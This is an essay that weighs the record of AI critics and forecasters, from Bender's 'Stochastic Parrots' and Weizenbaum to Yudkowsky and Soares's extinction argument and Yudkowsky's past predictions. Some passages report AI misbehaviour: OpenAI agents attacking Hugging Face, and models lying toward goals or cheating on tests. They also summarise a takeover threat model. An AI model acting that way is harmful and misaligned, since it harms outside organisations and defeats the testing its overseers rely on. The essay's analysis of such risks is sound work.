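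They were right that energy use would rise, although the estimate was inflated. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The paper also contains a shrewder but seldom quoted point, that running models might eventually use far more energy than training them. Google researchers reported in 2022 that running models already took about three fifths of the energy the company used for machine learning.

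The authors were wrong about at least one thing. They thought that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language and social attitudes. Companies now release new models every few months, and chatbots can search the web for recent events.

### What language models were supposed to be unable to do

Bender and colleagues' claims about the limits of the technology look much weaker. They wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in language models and that the text a model produces is not grounded in "any model of the world". They reasoned that the models learn only from the words themselves, without access to what the words refer to.

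Bender had made this argument with Alexander Koller in a 2020 paper, using the example of an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. The octopus learns to imitate the islanders' messages without seeing their world. Bender and Koller argued that it would fail if an islander chased by a bear asked for help in making a weapon from some sticks, because the answer requires connecting words with real things. Language models have given sensible answers to such questions since about 2023.

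The argument can be partly defended, because Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its data also linked words to the world, and many current models train on images as well as text. But systems trained only on symbols also provide evidence against the claim. In a 2023 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, and when they altered that representation, the model's moves changed to match.

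Bender's later work was, if anything, more categorical. In a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital in November 2023, Bender (2023) concluded that there were "almost no appropriate use cases" for large language models. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in early 2024, she and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, wrote that such models have no understanding of their own text, "let alone the ability to reason". They compared the models to Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer questions at random. They also dismissed OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, because the company would not let anyone inspect the data.

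In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions that a computer can check, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the solution could not have been in the training data, and a system that only stitched together sentences it had seen could not have produced the proofs. The objection that models do only this was reasonable in 2024.

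If understanding requires consciousness or an intention to communicate, the claim that the models do not understand may well be true, and a model would not refute it by proving a theorem. But a legislator deciding whether to worry about the models needs to know what they will be able to do, and the claim does not help predict that.

Bender and Hanna extended the argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They treat "AI" as a marketing term for many kinds of automation, and argue that people who promise machines will create a paradise and people who fear they will cause an apocalypse have both accepted the companies' sales pitch. They encourage readers to ask what a product automates and who benefits from it, and to refuse to use it where they can. The host of the podcast Voices of VR called an interview with them a canonical critique of large language models.

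The practical questions are worth asking however capable the models are, and a hospital should ask them even about a system that can prove theorems. The dismissal of extinction risk is weaker, because it has lost its main support if it rests on the idea that these machines cannot reason. Other objections, such as LeCun's argument that intelligent machines need not want power, do not depend on that idea. As with anyone else, being right about bias in 2021 does not make Bender a reliable guide to what machines would be able to do in 2026.

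### Earlier critics

The movement is much older than Gebru suggested when she told Rolling Stone that it was "more than a decade in the making". In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He found that users confided in it, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that brief contact with the program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

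Weizenbaum came closer to describing what the lawsuits against OpenAI allege than anyone did in 2021. The Rolling Stone article does not mention him, and "Stochastic Parrots" cites his book only as one of two references for the remark that people tend to read meaning into text.

His main argument has lasted better than claims about what machines cannot do. He thought people should never hand certain tasks to computers, such as those of a judge or a psychiatrist, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them". People who hold this view do not have to revise it when a company releases a better model. Many people would reject it, but they would have to do so on moral grounds.

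Evidence of bias is also older than most accounts suggest. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had used a program that marked down women and applicants with non-European names. The program reproduced the decisions of human selectors, as its designer had intended. Buolamwini and Gebru cited a 2012 study, co-written by an FBI employee, that found face recognition was less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. So American law enforcement had evidence of the problem eight years before the arrest of Robert Williams.

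These omissions weaken the claim to have warned first. They also complicate the idea that the warnings came largely from women and people of colour, which describes the leading researchers after about 2015 quite well but the earlier ones much less so. They do not weaken the case against biased software, and the 2012 study makes the police look worse.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

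Mitchell told Reuters in 2023 that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Many critics of the extinction statement shared her view. Some worried that the public would lose interest in ordinary harms, while others thought that legislators would write rules for imaginary machines and leave current products alone. Hanna and Bender suspected that companies wanted this, and described the voluntary commitments that AI firms made to the White House in the summer of 2023 as toothless.

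People outside AI ethics research made the complaint too. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the design of most language models and now heads the AI company Cohere, told O'Brien that talk of an extinction event was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts". An essay on Schneier on Security (2023) borrowed the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with "the actual agonies of the present". The essay is weaker on the motives of people who fear AI, where it relies on what Musk "reportedly" believes and on a widely held belief that the investor Jaan Tallinn has been dismissive about climate change.

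Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. They showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. They then asked how concerned participants were about various risks.

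The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. In all groups, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that frightening people about the future makes them worry less about present harms. It is less informative about slower effects, because reading a few headlines is very different from following the news for years.

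Critics can reply that public concern is not the same as policy or funding. A person can worry about two things without worrying less about either, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. The experiments did not measure effects on policy or funding, so they do not answer this objection.

The evidence on policy is thinner and does not clearly favour the critics. In a 2023 essay, Erich Grunewald looked at legislation, web searches and funding around the time of the pause letter and found little sign that work on current harms had suffered, though he could not know what would have happened without the letter. In Europe, commercial pressure seems to have been a bigger obstacle than fear of extinction. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit decisions,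 until December 2027 and August 2028. The push for delay came mainly from companies and governments worried about costs and competitiveness.

At the hearing in September 2024, the two sets of concerns did not conflict. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified that many people inside the leading companies believed their work could "lead to literal human extinction", according to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*. Mitchell spoke about consent, biased data and documentation. Both asked for more transparency, research on how to measure AI systems and better protection for whistleblowers, and Saunders told the senators that the witnesses could find common ground despite their different worries.

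The line between present and imagined harms has also moved since then. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company Mitchell had joined after Google. The attack was a small example of what AI risk advocates fear, an AI system acting against outsiders, and it harmed a real organisation.

A conflict remains over which systems a law should cover. The pause letter would have applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers only models trained with an enormous amount of computing power. The face-matching software behind the arrests in Detroit needs far less, so a legislature that regulates only the largest models because it fears extinction will leave that software unregulated, even if all its members say they care about both problems.

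## How If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies tells its authors' history

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should stop companies from making AI more capable. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. According to *Resources for Introduction*, they also wrote a long online supplement to answer common questions and give background they had left out of the book.

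Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's output improves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will pursue when its circumstances change. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. They expect a superintelligence made by current methods to have goals just as remote from what its makers intended. They argue that it would have better uses for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping people alive, and that it would win any conflict, leaving nobody to learn from the failure and try again. They therefore want an international agreement to halt the work.

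### From building superintelligence to warning about it

In the introduction, the authors call MIRI the "first organized group" to say that superintelligence was coming, that it might be hard to make it help people, and that someone should start on the problem early. On its website, MIRI claims to be the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem, but only "among the first" to recognise how important and dangerous superintelligence could be. The claim about organisations is probably true. Individuals, including Good in his 1958 lecture, had raised the problem much earlier but had not set up an institute to solve it.

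Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people, and in 2000 he founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins to do so. He was 20, and reasoned that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence would discover them, and that if none exist, it could not matter what the machine did. He later saw that a machine might work out what is right and still have no wish to do it.

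According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky began trying to build superintelligence in 2000, realised by 2001 that it might not act in humanity's interests, and understood by 2003 how hard it would be to ensure that it did. MIRI's website and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* both place the whole change between 2000 and 2003. So the institute was between one and three years old when it became the group that the introduction describes.

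Soares and Yudkowsky tell this story at their own expense, but in *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?* they also cite the change of course as evidence that they could abandon their present view. They write that they have "pivoted once" and would love to do it again. The change is fair evidence about Yudkowsky in 2001, but weaker evidence about either man in 2025, because by then both drew their salaries from an institute whose donors think the danger is real. They disclose this, and add that the whole advance for the book went towards publicising it.

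"Once" also simplifies the history. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, an essay on MIRI's strategy, says its author was already arguing in 2004 against the institute's plan to build a safe superintelligence itself, so the first change of course did not end the ambition to build one. MIRI's own timeline describes another "major pivot" that began in 2020. The count is defensible because these were changes of strategy rather than of opinion about the danger, but a reader who knows only the short version would think that Yudkowsky went directly from trying to build AI to warning about it.

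MIRI's technical work did not succeed. From 2013 to 2018 MIRI concentrated on mathematical problems that its staff thought alignment would depend on, and in 2017 it began exploring research that involved more engineering. By 2020 its leaders doubted that its research, or anyone else's, would produce results in time. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy called "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes its opening, in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". MIRI now states on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

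This failure is consistent with the book's claim that alignment is very hard, but by itself it is weak evidence for it. MIRI was small, and it chose its mathematical problems years before anyone knew that the most capable systems would be language models. Larger teams that can experiment on real models may do better.

To their credit, Yudkowsky and Soares also include a more damaging part of the history. At a conference MIRI organised, its staff introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to the first major funder of what became Google DeepMind. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they regard such effects with "ambivalence or regret".

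In this history, some of the most important people listened closely to the warnings, accepted that superintelligence was possible, and went off to build it, whereas most foresight claims include the complaint that nobody listened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that MIRI's warnings were the ones people had to dismiss if they wanted to build really intelligent machines. If so, the warning had the wrong effect on the people it reached, which gives less reason to expect a louder version to work than if it had been ignored. The authors now want voters and governments to act, where their earlier warnings had mostly reached people who were already interested in AI.

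### Hard calls and easy calls

In the introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", a hard call is a prediction that nobody can make reliably, such as the year a technology will arrive. An easy call is one where almost every path leads to the same result. lincolnquirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the main examples. Nobody knows which numbers a person will pick for tomorrow's lottery or which will come up, but the ticket will almost certainly lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will end up in a glass of hot water, but the cube will melt.

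Yudkowsky and Soares treat the arrival date of superintelligence as a hard call. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the supplement, they compare their position to Szilard's, who could not have told the US government in 1939 that an atomic bomb would be ready in six years. They argue that predicting what happens to everyone if someone builds superintelligence soon is an easy call, at least for a person with "enough background knowledge and careful reasoning".

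The distinction is sound, but uncertainty alone does not make a call easy. A Powerball ticket has about one chance in 292 million of winning the jackpot, and the draw favours no ticket over another. If half of all tickets won, people would know just as little about which numbers were coming, but nobody could predict the result for any one ticket. For the lottery comparison to apply to AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has to show that nearly all the goals a superintelligence might have would be fatal to people, and that training does not strongly favour the few that are safe.

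They argue for both. They say almost any goal could be pursued more efficiently without people around, and they use the story about evolution to argue that training produces goals nobody chose. The second step is more doubtful. Developers pick the data, reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour, then test the result and start again if they dislike it. These methods may not be enough, but they are not a random draw. The dispute over alignment is about how far they fall short of control, so anyone who accepts the lottery comparison has already accepted the authors' answer.

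The examples also suggest more certainty than the authors have. A lottery ticket losing and an ice cube melting are both far more certain than 99.999%, the confidence in disaster that Hinton once attributed to Yudkowsky. In a note to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, another page of the supplement, the authors correct him and call such a figure "an insane degree of confidence".

The same page contains the best evidence that most people who know the subject do not find the call easy. It quotes eleven researchers who worry about catastrophe. Legg said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011, Bengio said about 20% in 2023, and Hendrycks said about 20% in 2021 and over 80% in 2023. They were not all answering the same question, but the estimates range from 5% to over 80% in a list the authors compiled to support their case.

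Ten of the eleven quotations date from 2023 or later, so the list shows current opinion rather than early warning. The exception, Legg's, is not independent of the authors, because *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* reports that Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Elsewhere in the supplement, *Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?* states that "nearly half the field" shares the concern. The figure comes from a 2022 survey in which 48% of 738 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent in that half could still have thought a better outcome 90% likely.

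In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, the authors reply that the disagreement is a sign that AI is an immature field, more like alchemy than engineering. They say it would be reckless to keep making larger explosions while physicists still argued about how explosions work. This is a strong argument for caution, but it is less consistent with the claim that the outcome is an easy call, since alchemists were not good at predicting how their experiments would end either. A reader can safely conclude from the field's immaturity that nobody should be confident of a good outcome, and lincolnquirk found the authors most persuasive when they claimed only this much.

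### What the distinction does to the authors' record

If dates are hard calls, wrong dates do not count against the authors. Yudkowsky gave some early ones that he would not defend now. The distinction also excuses them for not foreseeing the technical route because, as they put it, "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints". That excuse is reasonable, as it was for Good's missed date.

If nobody could have predicted when fluent chatbots would arrive, then their arrival in 2022 earns no credit for the people who had been talking about AI the longest. In a post about a draft of the book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson writes that the world now shows "some of the signs and wonders" that Yudkowsky foretold. Aaronson's better examples, which do bear on the argument, are models that lie in pursuit of a goal or cheat on their own tests, and companies that drop their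 safety commitments as they race.

The excuse does not cover Yudkowsky's error in 2000, when he set out to build superintelligence. He was wrong about how it would end, not about a date or a method, even though he had thought hard about the question, which the book now presents as an easy call. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that he lacked the background knowledge then and acquired it within three years. That may well be true, but it means that a clever and deeply interested person can feel sure about this outcome and be mistaken. Readers have no outside test to show that his later certainty is better founded than his earlier one.

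Calls can also look easy only because everyone knows how they turned out. lincolnquirk searched the book for the phrase and listed what the authors apply it to. One entry is a call, from the standpoint of 1975, that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. Fischhoff's students found the British victory over the Gurkhas more predictable once they had heard about it, and the chess call may seem obvious for the same reason. A fair test would need calls that the authors had labelled easy before the results came in. The authors do include a seemingly easy call that would have been wrong. In 1972 the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived a fall of about ten kilometres when an airliner broke up, though anyone would have called her death certain. They offer this as a reason for hope.

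The distinction leaves several of their claims standing, some of them much easier to test than others:

- **Machines will surpass people at almost every mental task.** Events could confirm this at any time, but they can't refute it, because the authors give no date.
- **Training produces behaviour that developers did not intend.** This is testable now, and the evidence is on the authors' side. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face in 2026.
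- **Safety methods that work on weaker systems will fail on a superintelligence.** The authors describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap. So years of well-behaved chatbots would not count for much against the claim.
- **If anyone builds superintelligence by current methods, everyone dies.** Nobody can check this without running the experiment, and on the authors' account nobody would survive to record the result.

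The last claim is also conditional. If governments ban superintelligence and nothing terrible happens, the authors will not have been proved wrong. They argue similarly about the Cold War, saying that people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything were right about the danger and wrong only about humanity's ability to avoid it. They may be correct, and the same is true of any warning that people heed, such as one about a levee that engineers then repair. But because the claim is conditional, the authors' past is a poor guide to whether it is true. They make a similar point when they tell readers to judge the arguments and not the people making them.

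### Leaded petrol and Chernobyl

The book uses a good deal of history besides its authors' own. A late chapter about people who play down dangers brings up leaded petrol, for readers who find it hard to believe that companies would carry on with something so harmful. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, trace knowledge of lead's effects on the nervous system back to Roman times, and describe how experts at a one-day hearing in 1925 warned against adding it to fuel. In 1924, accidents at refineries had left workers dying of violent insanity. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, executives falsely claimed that there was no alternative, companies paid for friendly science, and it took fifty years for any challenge to have an effect.

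Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of leaded gasoline to argue that fairly ordinary people can convince themselves that a profitable product is safe. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who developed the lead additive, had suffered from lead poisoning himself, yet in 1924 he washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to persuade them it was safe.

The case fits Clarke's template for an ignored expert almost perfectly, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks self-interest would stop AI companies in time. But it does not support the claim that the danger from AI is real. In 1925 the experts could point to dead workers and centuries of medical experience with the same metal, while nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. The case also belongs to a familiar set of examples, since Needleman and Gee wrote their chapter for the European Environment Agency's second volume of late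 lessons. In the index to the supplement's *Introduction*, the authors concede that people are always panicking about things, but reply that some things are still dangerous. That is true, but it does not help the reader tell which things are dangerous.

The book uses Chernobyl for a different purpose, in a chapter on why alignment is a hard engineering problem. The chapter also discusses space probes, which nobody can fetch back for repair, and computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one case the designer forgot. A reactor illustrates speed, narrow margins and self-amplification. If the neutrons released immediately made each generation of the chain reaction 1% larger than the last, and a generation took a thousandth of a second, the reaction would grow about 20,000-fold in one second. A small share of the neutrons, well under 1%, arrive late and slow the reaction to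 a pace humans can manage. Operators can control the reactor only within the margin these late neutrons provide, and they lose control just beyond it.

In April 1986 the crew at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps until the diesel generators started. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer, told Resources that they should have done this safety test long before, and that the reactor's design was unstable in a certain range. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the tips of the control rods briefly sped up the reaction. Soviet engineers had noticed this fault at another plant in 1983, but nobody had fixed it.

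The people at Chernobyl understood their reactor's physics far better than anyone understands a language model, yet they lost control of the reactor within seconds, and a safety device helped cause the disaster. The comparison helps show how a small error could grow beyond its makers' control. But hundreds of other reactors have operated without exploding, and engineers modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors after the accident. Nuclear power therefore also supports LeCun's view that engineers learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue separately that a superintelligence would allow no second attempt, because Chernobyl cannot show that.

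The authors again use Szilard as a model of successful foresight. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells his disagreement with Fermi, whose first answer was "Nuts!". Isidor Rabi, who had taken Szilard's idea to Fermi, told him that a 10% chance was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The authors acknowledge that some possibilities are too remote to worry about. They also say that Fermi was wrong, which is fair about "Nuts!" but less fair about his 10% estimate, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

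Szilard could also test the crucial step in his argument harmlessly on a laboratory bench. Early in 1939, he and Walter Zinn ran an experiment at Columbia University and saw that uranium gave off the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Yudkowsky and Soares do not have this advantage, because by their own reasoning about "before" and "after", nobody can harmlessly test the crucial step in their argument.

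### The same history in 2023

Two earlier documents cover the past much more briefly. One is Yudkowsky's reply to the pause letter, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", published in TIME on 29 March 2023. According to its author note, he had worked on aligning AGI since 2001 and many regard him as a founder of the field. That year matches the book because it is when he began to worry. The note's history therefore starts a year after he founded an institute to bring about superintelligence, which the note does not mention.

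In the article, Yudkowsky relied more on his view of the problem than on his record. He wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under current conditions was that literally everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and thought countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

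That December, Senate leaders held a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios", one of a series on AI, and asked participants for written statements. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, introduced the institute as a research non-profit, founded in 2000, that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Each part is accurate, but a senator would naturally conclude that MIRI had been studying safety since 2000. The description was also going out of date, because according to MIRI's timeline, the institute moved much of its effort from research to communicating with the public in 2023.

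Bourgon's language was milder than Yudkowsky's. In his summary he spoke of a loss of control and offered steps that the United States could take immediately. He was bolder about timing than the book would be, telling the senators that developers would probably soon be able to build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. That timing is hard to predict. But senators decide what to do this year, so a danger without a date is difficult to present to them, and the temptation to supply one is understandable.

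The 2025 book gave its authors room for the whole story and, perhaps, more reason to tell it. A magazine reader or a senator mostly wants to know whether the speaker is qualified, and one line giving a founding date is enough for that. Someone reading a whole book by two people who predict the end of the world will probably wonder whether they have ever been wrong, so admitting a past mistake in the introduction can help.

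The publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduced on Libby's page for the book, calls the authors "two of the field's earliest researchers" and begins its account of their work with "For decades". Soares's announcement of the book, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, quotes an endorsement that also says both have studied AI for decades. When the book came out, Yudkowsky had worked on alignment for about 24 years, and Soares had been at MIRI for 11, having joined in 2014.

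## The same authors' earlier predictions, and the dispute over them

Yudkowsky has written publicly about advanced AI since the 1990s, so readers can check what he expected at each stage. The earlier predictions are mostly his because most date from before Soares joined MIRI. Several concern the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

| When | What Yudkowsky said | What happened |
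|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would probably arrive by 2010 | It still does not exist |
| 1999–2000 | People should aim to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005 | Nobody did |
| January 2001 | The Singularity would come in about 2008, or by 2020 at the latest | It did not |
| January 2002 | It would come between 2005 and 2020, more likely between 2008 and 2015 | It did not |
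| 2007–2008 | Training neural networks without understanding how they work was a poor route to AI | Companies built today's leading systems that way |
| From 2008 | A small team with little computing power would probably make the decisive breakthrough | Progress has come from large companies with enormous computing power |
| 2021 | AI had at least a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by the end of 2025 | Two companies' systems did so in July 2025 |
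| Before 2023 | Enlarging existing language models would not take them as far as GPT-4 | It did, and Yudkowsky said he had been wrong |

### Dates for the Singularity and for nanotechnology

In January 2001, a reader on a mailing list remarked that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date. In 2025, he and Soares published a book asking governments to prevent the event.

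He gave several reasons for the change. He had once imagined all of humanity pooling its computers to build the first self-improving AI, but now thought he had worked out how to build it himself on a cluster of ordinary machines. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He reasoned that because brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, the brain needs huge numbers of them working at once to do what a fast chip could do one step at a time. Nanotechnology, which builds materials and machines atom by atom, was also advancing much faster than he had expected.

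A year later, in *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave the range as 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He has since explained that the narrower range was his real guess, and that he had moved both ends outward until anything earlier or later seemed unlikely. His explanation makes the estimate a proper forecast, which turned out to be wrong.

Critics sometimes unfairly add an even earlier date, 2005. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed 2010 as a target for finishing a self-improving AI and preferred 2005, but wrote that this was "not the most likely date". He meant it as a deadline, because he thought nanotechnology was most likely to wipe out the human race and wanted a superintelligence to exist first. He allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly.

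He was less careful about nanotechnology. In an essay he last revised when he was about 20, he reported that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler expected it around 2013, and guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain. The field never produced anything like the machines he had in mind.

This false alarm could have done great harm, because Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence quickly, partly to get ahead of nanotechnology. If he had succeeded, he would have created the machine that he now thinks would kill everyone.

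The obvious defence of Yudkowsky's early predictions is his age, but accepting it means giving him no credit for some of his best early work. He has told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and has called 2002 and 2003 an "iffy call". It would be harsh to judge a man in his forties by an essay he wrote at 20. But in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a mind at or above the human level would benefit the world, and analysed how its psychology might differ from a person's, when few people were working on that question. A reader who excuses the nanotechnology date because he was 20 can't then count this report as proof that he was far-sighted at 21.

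Another defence is that Yudkowsky's missed dates are weak evidence against his other views, because arrival dates are what he and Soares now call "hard calls". That is sensible, but he did not hold this position in 2001, when he gave technical reasons for his date and considered 2025 absurdly late. He seems to have learned partly from his own mistakes that arrival dates are hard to predict.

### The plan to build it

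*The Plan to Singularity* originally called for volunteers to write the core software openly and for a whole industry to grow up around it, as had happened with the web. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project to program. After he founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note that most of this was obsolete. He now thought a small private research team could design the AI with far fewer resources.

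The institute also worked on a programming language called Flare, whose documentation promised to solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". In about 2005 Yudkowsky was still telling would-be recruits that a few brilliant people might be enough. He had some reason besides optimism to want a small team, since a small group of careful people could agree to abandon a design they could not show to be safe. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* asks why so few people tried to talk him out of the plan if it was bad even by the standards of the time.

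Yudkowsky's view of regulation has changed a great deal. In the plan, he urged supporters to "be prepared to move against attempts to regulate the development of AI" and to evade any rules that passed. He thought certain laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Years later, in the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he still doubted that any law could delay AI for long. In 2025 he asked governments to halt AI development worldwide.

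Opponents could quote the plan to embarrass him, but it also supports his present proposal. It shows how a determined developer would respond to a ban in one country, which is a good reason to want an international ban.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky argued for years with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about how suddenly AI would overtake people. They had already disagreed in September 1998, when Yudkowsky (1998) said in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that a passage Hanson had criticised was meant to illustrate explosive growth, not to prove that it would happen. Their main exchange took place on a blog in 2008.

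Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company that claims it will use its tools to make better tools until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. In his collected debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something as momentous as the invention of brains. He thought a machine able to improve its own intelligence would qualify. Hanson expected many groups to make gradual progress and share it.

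Yudkowsky described the scenario he had in mind with a phrase he had borrowed, "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would combine a few deep insights of its own with published research and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, lists the main reasons Yudkowsky gave for thinking that a few insights could be enough:

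- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
- The brain does not look very complicated next to, say, a computer's operating system.
- A fairly small change in the design of the brain separates people from chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees cannot compete with people in any branch of science.
- Natural selection is a simple process, and it produced the human mind.

These points suggest that a powerful mind might have a compact design, but they are little help in estimating how much computing power or experience it would take to find the design or make it work. Garfinkel observes that someone could accept the point about the genome and still think computing power was the main obstacle.

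Hanson has so far been more accurate than Yudkowsky on this question. He argued that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", roughly what is now called data, and the leading models need enormous amounts of both. Hanson was wrong about other things. For example, he praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end. In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that he had been more accurate than Hanson overall, and cited programs such as AlphaZero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero is a fair example, because it used a general learning method and was not taught the accumulated knowledge of human players.

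In his main text, Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, but that figure came from Hanson during the debate. In a note, Garfinkel prints Yudkowsky's reply that it "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end. Yudkowsky expected it to take some years to bring an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by a factor of a hundred to a million before it developed nanotechnology. That is still an extreme prediction. If the factor refers to economic output, as Garfinkel assumes, even a hundredfold rise would take about 150 years at 3% annual growth.

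The explosion may still happen, so nobody can yet call that part of the prediction wrong. But Yudkowsky also expected AI to have little effect on the world before the breakthrough in the basement, and that has already proved false. By September 2025, ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users.

### Neural networks and GPT-4

In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote a parable about people who try to build a machine that can add without knowing how arithmetic works. He mocked their proposals, including one to train a neural network to do sums without anyone understanding how it did them. Developers have since done more or less that with both arithmetic and language.

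His defenders reply that he never said neural networks could not work. He objected that nobody understood their inner workings well enough to trust them with great power, which is still true and is now central to the book. His defenders also point out that neural networks were unimpressive in 2008, when one of their best results was recognizing handwritten digits. Almost everyone underestimated them, though Legg was an exception.

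Yudkowsky was right that the networks would be hard to understand. But he had also argued that people would need a deep theory of intelligence before they could build it, which was a mistake about how AI would develop, not just when. This mistake also affected his work, because MIRI spent years on mathematics that assumed such a theory would matter.

He has admitted part of this. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected "this paradigm" to go, and said that people should notice when this happens and say "oops". He still did not think that adding layers to the same kind of model would lead all the way to AGI. The admission is to his credit, and it means that he had not expected the model whose release prompted so many people to return to his warnings.

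### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky's best numerical forecast came from a November 2021 argument with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to develop more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. In his February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his own probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%.

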